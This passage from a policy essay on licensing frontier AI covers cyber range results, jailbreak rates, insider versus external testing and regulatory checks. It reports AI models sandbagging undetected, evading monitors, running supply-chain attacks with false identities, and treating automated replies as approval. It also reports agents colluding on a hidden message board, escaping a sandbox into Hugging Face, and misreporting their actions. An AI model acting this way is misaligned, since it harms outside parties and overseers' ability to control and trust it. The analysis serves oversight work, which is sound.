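UK AISI then built a harder range, called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Building it took five months, and UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1, UK AISI announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve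 hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limitations. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most organizations' networks. A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems that they should have had to break into. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization.

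The setup error matters a lot for judging whether Astra could get in from outside, and much less for judging what it could do once inside. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same unintended advantage and still made no progress, so the jump in ability between the two generations looks real.

One test, The Last Ones, went from unsolved to superseded in about eight months. A statute that named a particular test would probably be obsolete before anyone applied for a license, so the law should name the harm to be tested for and let the licensing authority replace the tests.

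Thresholds last longer, but they leave more room for argument. OpenAI says a model reaches its "Critical" level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and by the release in September it had concluded that Astra had. Yet *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in testing before release the model solved none of the hardest challenges, which the company rated "Elite". OpenAI read its own definition cautiously, but if a license depended on the word "many", a developer's lawyers would probably argue that the model had not reached the threshold.

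### Loss of control and automated AI research

Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't easily stop it. Testers break this into the abilities a model would need: copying itself to other machines, escaping its sandbox (the isolated environment in which testers run it), evading the systems that monitor it, and deliberately doing badly on a test to hide what it can do. UK AISI has published test suites for copying and for sandbox escape.

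These are still capability tests, because the testers tell the model to try. In December 2025, UK AISI had seen only early signs of such abilities, and only under tightly controlled conditions, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Nine months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra, when told to, could underperform on tests without being caught by monitors designed to detect this. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. Once a model has the ability, the case for its safety depends on behavior tests. OpenAI released Astra anyway, largely because such tests suggested that it was less inclined than its predecessor to break rules.

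Automated AI research differs from the other three main domains because the capability would not hurt anyone directly. The fear is that a model able to do the work of a laboratory's researchers would help build its successor, which would build the next one even faster, until models improved more quickly than anyone could test them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, lists this among the problems that the state has yet to address.

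Marlow could test for it by giving Heron a research problem, such as making a small model learn faster, and comparing its result with that of human engineers who have the same hardware and number of days. A rougher indicator is the length of software tasks that models can complete. UK AISI calculates from figures published by METR, a nonprofit, that this length has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Neither method measures how well a model chooses which problem to work on, which may be the hardest part of research to automate.

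A threshold here might have to be based on company records rather than a test score, for example on whether Heron has doubled the speed of Marlow's own research. It would also have to apply to internal use, because the harm would begin there.

### Which harms the law names

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying and discrimination. Later rules differ on which risks to include.

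The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary document that developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Neither document lists automated AI research as a harm in itself.

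Other American measures mostly resemble California's. Ziosi and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and the FRONTIER Act also focuses its duties on catastrophic risk. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, as introduced in 2025, is broader, covering loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure as well as damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labor market.

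The wording of California's definition affects which tests are relevant. The definition covers weapons if a model helps people make them, so a trial with volunteers is the right evidence. It covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful oversight, so the right evidence is a test on a cyber range where the model works alone. If Heron made a mediocre criminal very good at cyberattacks while the criminal directed every step, that would arguably fall outside the cyber part of the definition. UK AISI did not measure that kind of help on Zero Energy either.

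Persuasion is the most contested domain. Europe includes it as harmful manipulation, but OpenAI removed it from its framework for severe risks in April 2025. Researchers can measure it well enough by comparing people's opinions before and after they talk to a model, and UK AISI has published a large study of this kind in *Science*. The objection to making it a license condition is that persuasion is usually legal and often welcome. Nobody has a convincing threshold for too much of it, and an authority that could refuse a license because a model is too persuasive would have power over political speech. It therefore seems better to publish the measurements than to block a release because of them.

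Harm from discrimination is difficult to test for because it depends heavily on how a model is used. A test can show that Heron rates identical résumés differently when the names change, but whether anyone is denied a job as a result depends on the employer using it. IBM's argument at the 2023 hearing, that rules should depend on how AI is used, is strongest here.

Harm to children is easier to test. In OpenAI's system card, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six areas that the company tests for users under 18, including self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content. OpenAI built these tests from deliberately difficult conversations, so the scores do not measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. The harms are serious and affect far more families than any laboratory accident has, but whether they belong in a license is disputed. A developer can correct how its chatbot talks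 to teenagers soon after the first reports, and a consumer protection agency can order it to, but nobody can recall a pathogen. The power to block a release is therefore most useful against harms that could not be contained afterward, though legislators who want parents' support for a licensing bill may find that distinction hard to defend.

### Testing with and without the safeguards

Safeguards come in layers, from trained refusals to account checks, and a test result means little unless the authority knows which layers were on. OpenAI has published tests of Astra against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into complying with requests it would otherwise refuse. It ran these tests without the filters used in the public product, so the results measure only one layer.

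Testers have so far been able to get past the safeguards, so asking only whether they can is not very useful. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works for most forbidden requests, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, about a 40-fold improvement according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. That improvement may not last, since UK AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

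Repeated attempts explain why a high refusal rate can mislead. If each attempt has a probability p of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 15 times has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. Real attackers can also improve their chances by learning from their failures, while developers can reduce them by closing suspicious accounts. A license application should therefore report the success rate for a stated number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, did this for a related attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

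For capability tests, the safeguards should be off. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's models on its ranges, it disabled their cyber filters "to measure underlying capability", in OpenAI's words. That result shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, if a thief stole the weights, or if the developer published them. The test with safeguards shows what a criminal with an ordinary account could get. An authority needs both, as Heron's possible results illustrate:

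| Safeguards off | Safeguards on | What the authority can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Heron can't take over the hospital network | Testers get past the refusals | The weak refusals matter little for this harm, until an update makes Heron more capable |
| Heron takes over the network | Testers fail after weeks of trying | Marlow might offer Heron as a monitored service, but must protect the weights from theft and not publish them |
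| Heron takes over the network | Testers get through in an afternoon | Marlow should fix the safeguards first, or restrict Heron to customers it has vetted |
| Nobody tested this | Heron refuses every request | Very little, because nobody knows what the refusals are holding back |

The last row deserves the most attention because it can look like a good result. A developer that submitted only tests of its finished product could report that the model refused every harmful request, even though a single new jailbreak could let someone use it to cause serious harm.

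Refusals and filters offer little protection in open models, so one alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. UK AISI tried this on open models that work with proteins and found it effective, though fine-tuning might undo the effect.

### What a model does unasked

Testers build a behavior test by adding a temptation or an obstacle to an ordinary task. OpenAI placed its models in mock workplaces with email, purchasing and project software, first without and then with a policy on when to ask for approval. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorized purchase or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases without the policy and 8.0% with it. Astra's rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. The policy more than halved Sol's rate, but a business building its own product on the model might leave it out.

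Before Astra's release, UK AISI ran a higher-stakes test, designed after real incidents in which models attacked open-source software projects. It gave each model a difficult cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real system. The model's cyber filters were off.

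GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on outside software projects to reach its target in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

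OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure, 60 of 499 runs (12%), for what appears to be the same test. The card was published more than three weeks before UK AISI's account, while UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments, which might explain the gap.

OpenAI had run a similar test, in which it gave the models very hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra behaved much better than its predecessor in OpenAI's test but much worse in UK AISI's. Small differences in the setup, such as whether the instructions mention the internet, may explain the conflicting results. An authority that had seen only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong general conclusion, so authorities should require several behavior tests and have outsiders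 design some of them.

Tests like these also don't show how often a model misbehaves in normal work, because testers design the scenarios to provoke misbehavior. To estimate that, OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own engineers with Astra in place of the original model. An automated monitor flagged serious misconduct, such as using a password without authorization, in 34 of the tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious incidents.

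Clear instructions reduce some of this behavior. According to the system card, Astra's attacks fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when UK AISI rewrote its exercise to state more explicitly that the internet was off limits. An authority could require Marlow to build such limits into its own products, but it could not count on every customer to write them. Even 2 in 500 is a high rate for a model that can take over a company's network.

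## Testing by the developer's own staff

Marlow's employees will run most of the tests on Heron, no matter what testing a licensing law requires from outsiders. They have the model long before anyone else, and only they can change it when a test goes badly. A licensing authority would therefore need their results, but it could not simply believe them, because they work for the company that wants to sell Heron.

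### What insiders can do

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Internal testers can compare checkpoints to see when an ability or a bad habit appears. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's control over its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers, grew during reinforcement learning. Earlier models had not shown this pattern. OpenAI's monitors read the chain of thought for signs of misconduct, and a model that controls what it writes there can leave those signs out. Someone who received only the finished model could have measured this ability but not traced when it emerged, which is a clue to its cause.

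A developer's own staff can also examine things that outsiders rarely see, such as the training data and the activity inside the model. Before Astra's release, Apollo Research, an outside testing group, measured how often the model wrote in its chain of thought that it was being tested. Apollo could compare that rate only with GPT-5.5's because, unlike OpenAI's own staff, it had no access to the chain of thought of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

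Another advantage is that the developer's staff can repeat a test after every fix. Suppose Heron refuses to attack a hospital unless the user claims to be the hospital's IT contractor. Marlow's staff can retrain it, try the trick again that week, and rerun the older tests, since one repair can undo another. OpenAI retried tricks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

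Staff who keep adjusting a model until it passes a test may end up measuring their own adjustments. To guard against this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking program that had played no part in Astra's training, and it wrote two tests of obedience to restrictions only after training had ended. In one, an automated reviewer blocked an action. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer, while Sol tried in 5% of runs. In the other, the obstacle was a warning or an access error, and Astra looked for a way past it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. The second result is less flattering, which is a reason to trust that OpenAI did not train Astra to pass the test.

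Insiders can also observe a model every day, because a developer's engineers are among its first users, but only if they monitor what it does. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), for months before the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents had cooperated by leaving notes on a message board that employees did not know about. OpenAI had been monitoring only the work it considered riskiest.

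OpenAI has since widened its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also replayed the Hugging Face records through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened.

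On September 20, an OpenAI research model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for about two and a half hours, Mint reported in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under a rule OpenAI published in August, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This alert may have had a lower priority, but outside the company, only a regulator with the logs could find out. OpenAI says it can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

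### GPT-6 Astra, from test result to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out its policy for severe risks. After testing, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, recommends a level and type of safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If a model reaches the "High" level in a dangerous capability, OpenAI will not deploy it until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At "Critical", the level above, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

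Astra triggered this process in the first week of August 2026, when a few days of internal tests showed a jump in its hacking ability. On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company acted without waiting for proof that Astra had reached that level. That is a good rule for a licensing law to copy, because proof can take weeks and the model is already running inside the company.

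OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, encrypted Astra's checkpoints, and began monitoring every use of the model that involved tools. It also introduced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and these could block a version of Astra from internal use. Versions that passed went to a restricted group before more of the company's engineers could use them. A license might impose a similar rule for internal deployment, but OpenAI wrote and applied this one itself and could drop it.

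OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. Experts had Astra attack a hardened web browser. It found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer once the browser opened a file. On a hardened operating system, it started with an ordinary account and gained full control. OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification on September 1.

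In the same announcement, OpenAI said it would release Astra soon. The safeguards Astra needed depended on its classification, and OpenAI judged that they were now in place. The most advanced cyber functions would go first to a small group of testers and later, through the Daybreak Blue program, to more people who defend networks. On September 3 OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

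The executives had to weigh conflicting evidence. Astra broke rules less often than Sol in nearly all of OpenAI's own tests, but it had also attacked outside software projects in UK AISI's simulation, and monitors could learn less from its chain of thought than from those of earlier models. OpenAI wrote that if later models continued the trend, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehavior. It still released Astra, treating monitoring as a second layer behind the model's own good behavior. That judgment is defensible, but it relies on the behavior tests while the means of checking them is getting weaker. The framework has no formula for this trade-off, and people with the same evidence but no product to launch might have waited.

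The public got the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, on the day of release. On September 9, OpenAI removed a chart comparing models from the card and added a warning that a test without failures does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. On September 22, it changed Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test incorrectly. These corrections don't undermine the case for release, and OpenAI deserves credit for dating and listing them. But if the card had been a license application, the authority would have approved it with a wrong table in it. A law should require developers to report such corrections promptly and let the authority reopen a decision when a correction matters to it.

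### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back

On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and for telling users what work it had done (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, and it did not always report its actions accurately.

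The model had also improved by giving up less easily on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This persistence may well be connected to its overreach. An agent that keeps trying after an error message is useful when the error is a typing mistake, but a nuisance or worse when the error means it has no permission to continue. Customers will notice the persistence long before the overreach, so a company that tests only for what customers notice would have released this model.

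No law required OpenAI to hold the model back, so the case is better evidence than any written policy that internal tests can stop a commercial release. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level only weeks before, which suggests that behavior mattered more than capability in both decisions.

Press accounts of the case give no scores or pass mark, so they don't show what standard OpenAI applied. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not say which ones, as The Free Press Journal noted in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The decision came days after OpenAI had halted work on its most capable models because of the September 20 incident, and after a summer of embarrassing disclosures. It's hard to know whether the same results would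 have stopped the launch without those events. A licensing authority should also ask for test results on abandoned models, because a developer may build the next model from one that failed.

### The conflict of interest

Any developer that tests its own model has a conflict of interest, because it chooses the tests, decides what counts as passing and writes the description that everyone else reads. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders who rely on public information can seldom tell whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

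Nobody has to lie for it to distort the results. Suppose a model is dangerous, but the test is noisy enough that it has a 30% chance of passing on any one attempt. Marlow's staff see a failure, suspect a faulty setup, adjust something and try again, which is what good engineers do. If they try five times and stop looking for faults as soon as the model passes, the chance that they end up with a pass is

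1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 = 83%

Every person involved may believe that the last setup was the correct one.

Developers also have discretion in how they word their standards. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, risks are "sufficiently minimized" when the company's leadership thinks so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document that covers its legal duties, says the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently because the company's own practices may go further than the law requires. Still, anyone reading that a model poses no catastrophic risk has to check which definition the company is using.

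The developer can also rewrite the policy. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such documents typically include both conditions for halting development and plans for revision. Anthropic, for example, had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate to a model's dangers. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic instead offered published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

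Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one company does little good if the others carry on. The less careful developers would then set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its influence over how the technology develops. This is a serious argument, but it also supports a license, which would bind competitors too, at least those under the same law. The promise was meant for a situation in which keeping it would be hardest, and Anthropic revised it before that situation arose. Revisions can also make a policy stricter. OpenAI announced in August that it would extend its own framework, and in September it wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. With a license, Marlow could still propose changes in either direction, but the old rule would hold until the authority agreed to a weaker one.

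### How a regulator could check the tests

An authority can check Marlow's results without repeating all of them. Under California's SB 53, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims, an approach Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify." A license could go further by combining several checks, each covering a weakness in the others.

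| Check | What Marlow has to do | What it could still get away with |
|---|---|---|
| Registered plan | File the tests, settings and pass marks before seeing any results | Choosing easy tests, if nobody reviews the plan |
| Retained logs | Keep a record of every run, including failures and abandoned setups | Leaving out runs made on an unrecorded machine |
| Reruns of a sample | Let the authority repeat tests of its choice on the same version of Heron | Weak elicitation, which a faithful rerun would reproduce |
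| Penalties for false statements | Have a named executive sign the results | Vague claims that are hard to prove false |
| Whistleblower protection | Let staff take concerns to the authority without telling Marlow | Problems that no employee has noticed or dares to report |

Under the registered plan, Marlow in the example above could still fix a faulty setup and try again, but it would have to report all five attempts and explain the changes. Testers often find the worst behavior while looking for something else, so the plan must let them run any extra tests they like, as long as the report marks those tests as additions.

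The authority needs to rerun only a few tests if it picks them at random. Suppose Marlow reports 200 results and has falsified 10 of them. If the authority repeats 20 tests, it has a 66% chance of including at least one false result. If it repeats 40, the chance is 90%. Models don't give the same answer every time, so the authority would have to compare success rates rather than single runs. If Heron took over the hospital network in 2 of Marlow's 10 runs and 3 of the authority's 10, the difference would not be evidence of fraud. The authority also needs to know that it is testing the right model. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, filed with the plan, would show whether Marlow had substituted a less dangerous one.

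Fines need to be large. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A developer that spends $10 billion on AI in 36 months, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a "very large" developer, spends $1 million in less than three hours. Refusing or withdrawing the license would be a much stronger threat, and so would personal liability for the executive who signed.

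Whistleblowers may be the only source for some facts, such as a manager telling a tester to stop looking. SB 53 protects employees who work on severe risks when they report a danger. Employees need a channel that the developer doesn't control, because even friendly arrangements with outsiders tend to limit what the outsiders can disclose. Apollo Research is now examining OpenAI's models from inside the company, under terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to attest.

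These checks would make deception harder but not impossible. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet achievable, for technical and organizational reasons.

### Drug trials and aircraft certification

Other regulators have long relied on tests that the applicant runs. In the United States, a drug company pays for and organizes trials of its own drug. Before it gives an experimental drug to people, it must send its plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. When the company applies for approval, it submits the patient data. FDA statisticians redo the analysis, and inspectors visit trial sites to compare the submitted figures with the medical records.

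The benefit of knowing about every trial is measurable. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 74 antidepressant studies with what had appeared in journals. The FDA had judged 51% of the studies positive, but someone reading the journals would have thought 94% were. The difference came from which trials the companies and their researchers published and how they described them. An AI authority that saw only system cards would likewise depend on which tests developers chose to report and how they described them.

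The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees carry out parts of certification on its behalf, so an engineer on Boeing's payroll may decide whether Boeing's design complies with the rules. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

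The inquiries found that test results existed but had not reached the people who needed them. According to the House transportation committee's final report (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the outcome catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA said they had perceived potential undue pressure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function, and that the agency was too little involved to judge it independently.

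Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during flight testing. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. Marlow could easily repeat that mistake if it retrained Heron after the authority had seen the test results and told someone there who didn't realize what the change meant.

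The drug model suits an AI license better, because the company runs the tests and the agency judges the results, but it doesn't transfer completely. Doctors at many hospitals run drug trials and keep their own records, which an FDA inspector can compare with the company's data. Marlow would keep its test logs on its own servers. It could send the authority a fingerprint of each log as the test finishes, which would at least reveal later editing. The FDA also employs people who can reanalyze a trial, while a new AI authority would start with few people who could reanalyze Heron's tests. The authority would be tempted to deputize Marlow's engineers, much as the FAA deputized Boeing's. Congress kept the FAA's system after the 737 MAX crashes, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and prohibited their supervisors from interfering with them.

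## Who qualifies as an external tester

A licensing authority that doesn't want to rely on Marlow's engineers needs people from outside the company to run or repeat the tests. Smith called for testing by "internal and external experts" but didn't specify who the external experts would be. The phrase could cover a consultant whom Marlow hires briefly. A good external tester needs the skill to draw out what a model can do, independence from the developer, clearance to see secret information, and enough staff to finish on time. No existing organization has all of these for every kind of test.

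### The candidates

| Tester | Competence | Independence | Security clearance | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bodies (CAISI, UK AISI, the NSA) | Strong on cyberattacks and weapons | Take no fees from developers, but answer to politicians | Available to staff who need it | Depends on budgets and hiring |
| Licensed private verifiers | Unproven, since no such licenses exist yet | Developers would choose and pay them | Possible, as for defense contractors | Could grow with demand |
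| Specialist organizations (METR, Apollo Research) | Strong on autonomy and behavior tests | Need developers' cooperation, and some sell them services | Scarce | Small teams |
| Individual domain experts | Deep in one field, often weak on AI | Developers usually pick and pay them | Some have it from earlier jobs | A few days each |

The main American government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. CAISI announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, it added Google, Microsoft, and xAI, bringing the total to five companies, not including Meta. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards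 reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies can take part in the testing. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments.

By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. If all of them came after the first agreements, CAISI averaged about two a month. The total includes evaluations of unreleased models, but NIST gave no breakdown by length, subject or stage of release. A two-day check of an update and a month-long examination of a new model may each count as one evaluation. The total is therefore good evidence that CAISI can test regularly, but not that it could examine every frontier model thoroughly before a deadline.

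UK AISI has a stronger public record, with its own cyber ranges and published accounts of what went wrong in its tests. But an American authority could not order a British agency to test Heron.

The American AI Security Act would make the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, a tester. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA their models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would check whether the models pose serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It probably knows more about breaking into networks than any other candidate, but it has no obvious expertise in growing viruses and would need help from other agencies.

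Specialist organizations such as METR and Apollo Research tend to know a few kinds of test very well. Apollo studies whether models deceive their developers, so it would be a sensible choice to test whether Heron hides its mistakes, but not whether Heron can help make nerve gas.

Individual experts fill such gaps. A virologist can tell whether Heron's advice would work in a laboratory, which a programmer can't. But the virologist may accept a refusal that an experienced tester would get around in ten minutes, and so underestimate what Heron can do. A licensing law should therefore treat individual experts as members of a qualified team, not as a substitute for one.

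### Licensing the testers

Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal government would license private testers instead of models. An organization that wanted to become an IVO, the kind of verifier that very large developers would have to retain, would send the Under Secretary of Commerce a plan covering:

- the benchmarks and methods it would use to judge a developer's safeguards;
- how it would prescribe fixes and check that the developer had made them;
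- how it would keep its methods up to date as models change;
- the technical qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors it planned to use.

The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant had demonstrated its independence from the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise on granting and revoking licenses.

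An adequate plan must ensure "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" in the models the IVO assesses. The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A specialist in network intrusion can measure how often Heron takes over a hospital's computers, but has no special ability to weigh that risk against the medical research Heron might speed up. An IVO that declared the benefits greater would be making a political judgment, and the bill's licensing criteria don't test for the ability to make it. It would be better for IVOs to report the risk and leave the weighing to officials who answer to voters.

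An IVO could lose its license if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed seriously from the plan, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' draft of the bill, it could also lose the license if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives an IVO a strong reason to put its doubts in writing, but the IVO may also fill its reports with so many defensive warnings that a regulator can't tell which ones matter.

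Lawsuits would add little pressure on an IVO to be careful. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only over death or serious injury caused by its willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of such misconduct. Without this protection, one disaster could bankrupt a small verifier, and few organizations might take the work. But the protection makes loss of the license the main penalty for carelessness, and the official who would impose that penalty is the one who approved the IVO's plan.

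An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists, who would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The IVO would stay responsible for the result. A general firm could then bring in METR to test for autonomy and a virologist to test for biological risks, which seems more realistic than expecting one organization to have expertise in every kind of harm.

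The bill itself sets the main independence rules for the separate annual audit of large developers. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the results. IVOs' judgment matters more, but the bill leaves their rules on conflicts and funding to the Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write them. Congress could easily make the auditors' rules a minimum for IVOs too.

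The auditor must also be competent, which includes having employed or contracted with people who know frontier-model safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring a few such people. That is a reasonable qualification for checking whether Marlow did what it promised, but a weak one for finding out what Heron can do.

### Rules in Europe, California and Illinois

Other jurisdictions have written their own qualification rules, for evaluators who test models and for auditors who check companies.

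| Rule | How a tester or auditor qualifies | Main independence rule | Must developers use one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Academic or professional expertise, and strict security | Evaluators must be independent and external | Yes, if they sign the Code, with two exceptions |
| California SB 813 | The state designates it as an IVO | No dependence on the developer's management, and no pay tied to results | No |
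| California AB 1405 | It registers with the state | No conflicting interests and no auditing of its own work | No, but only registered auditors may do the audits it covers |
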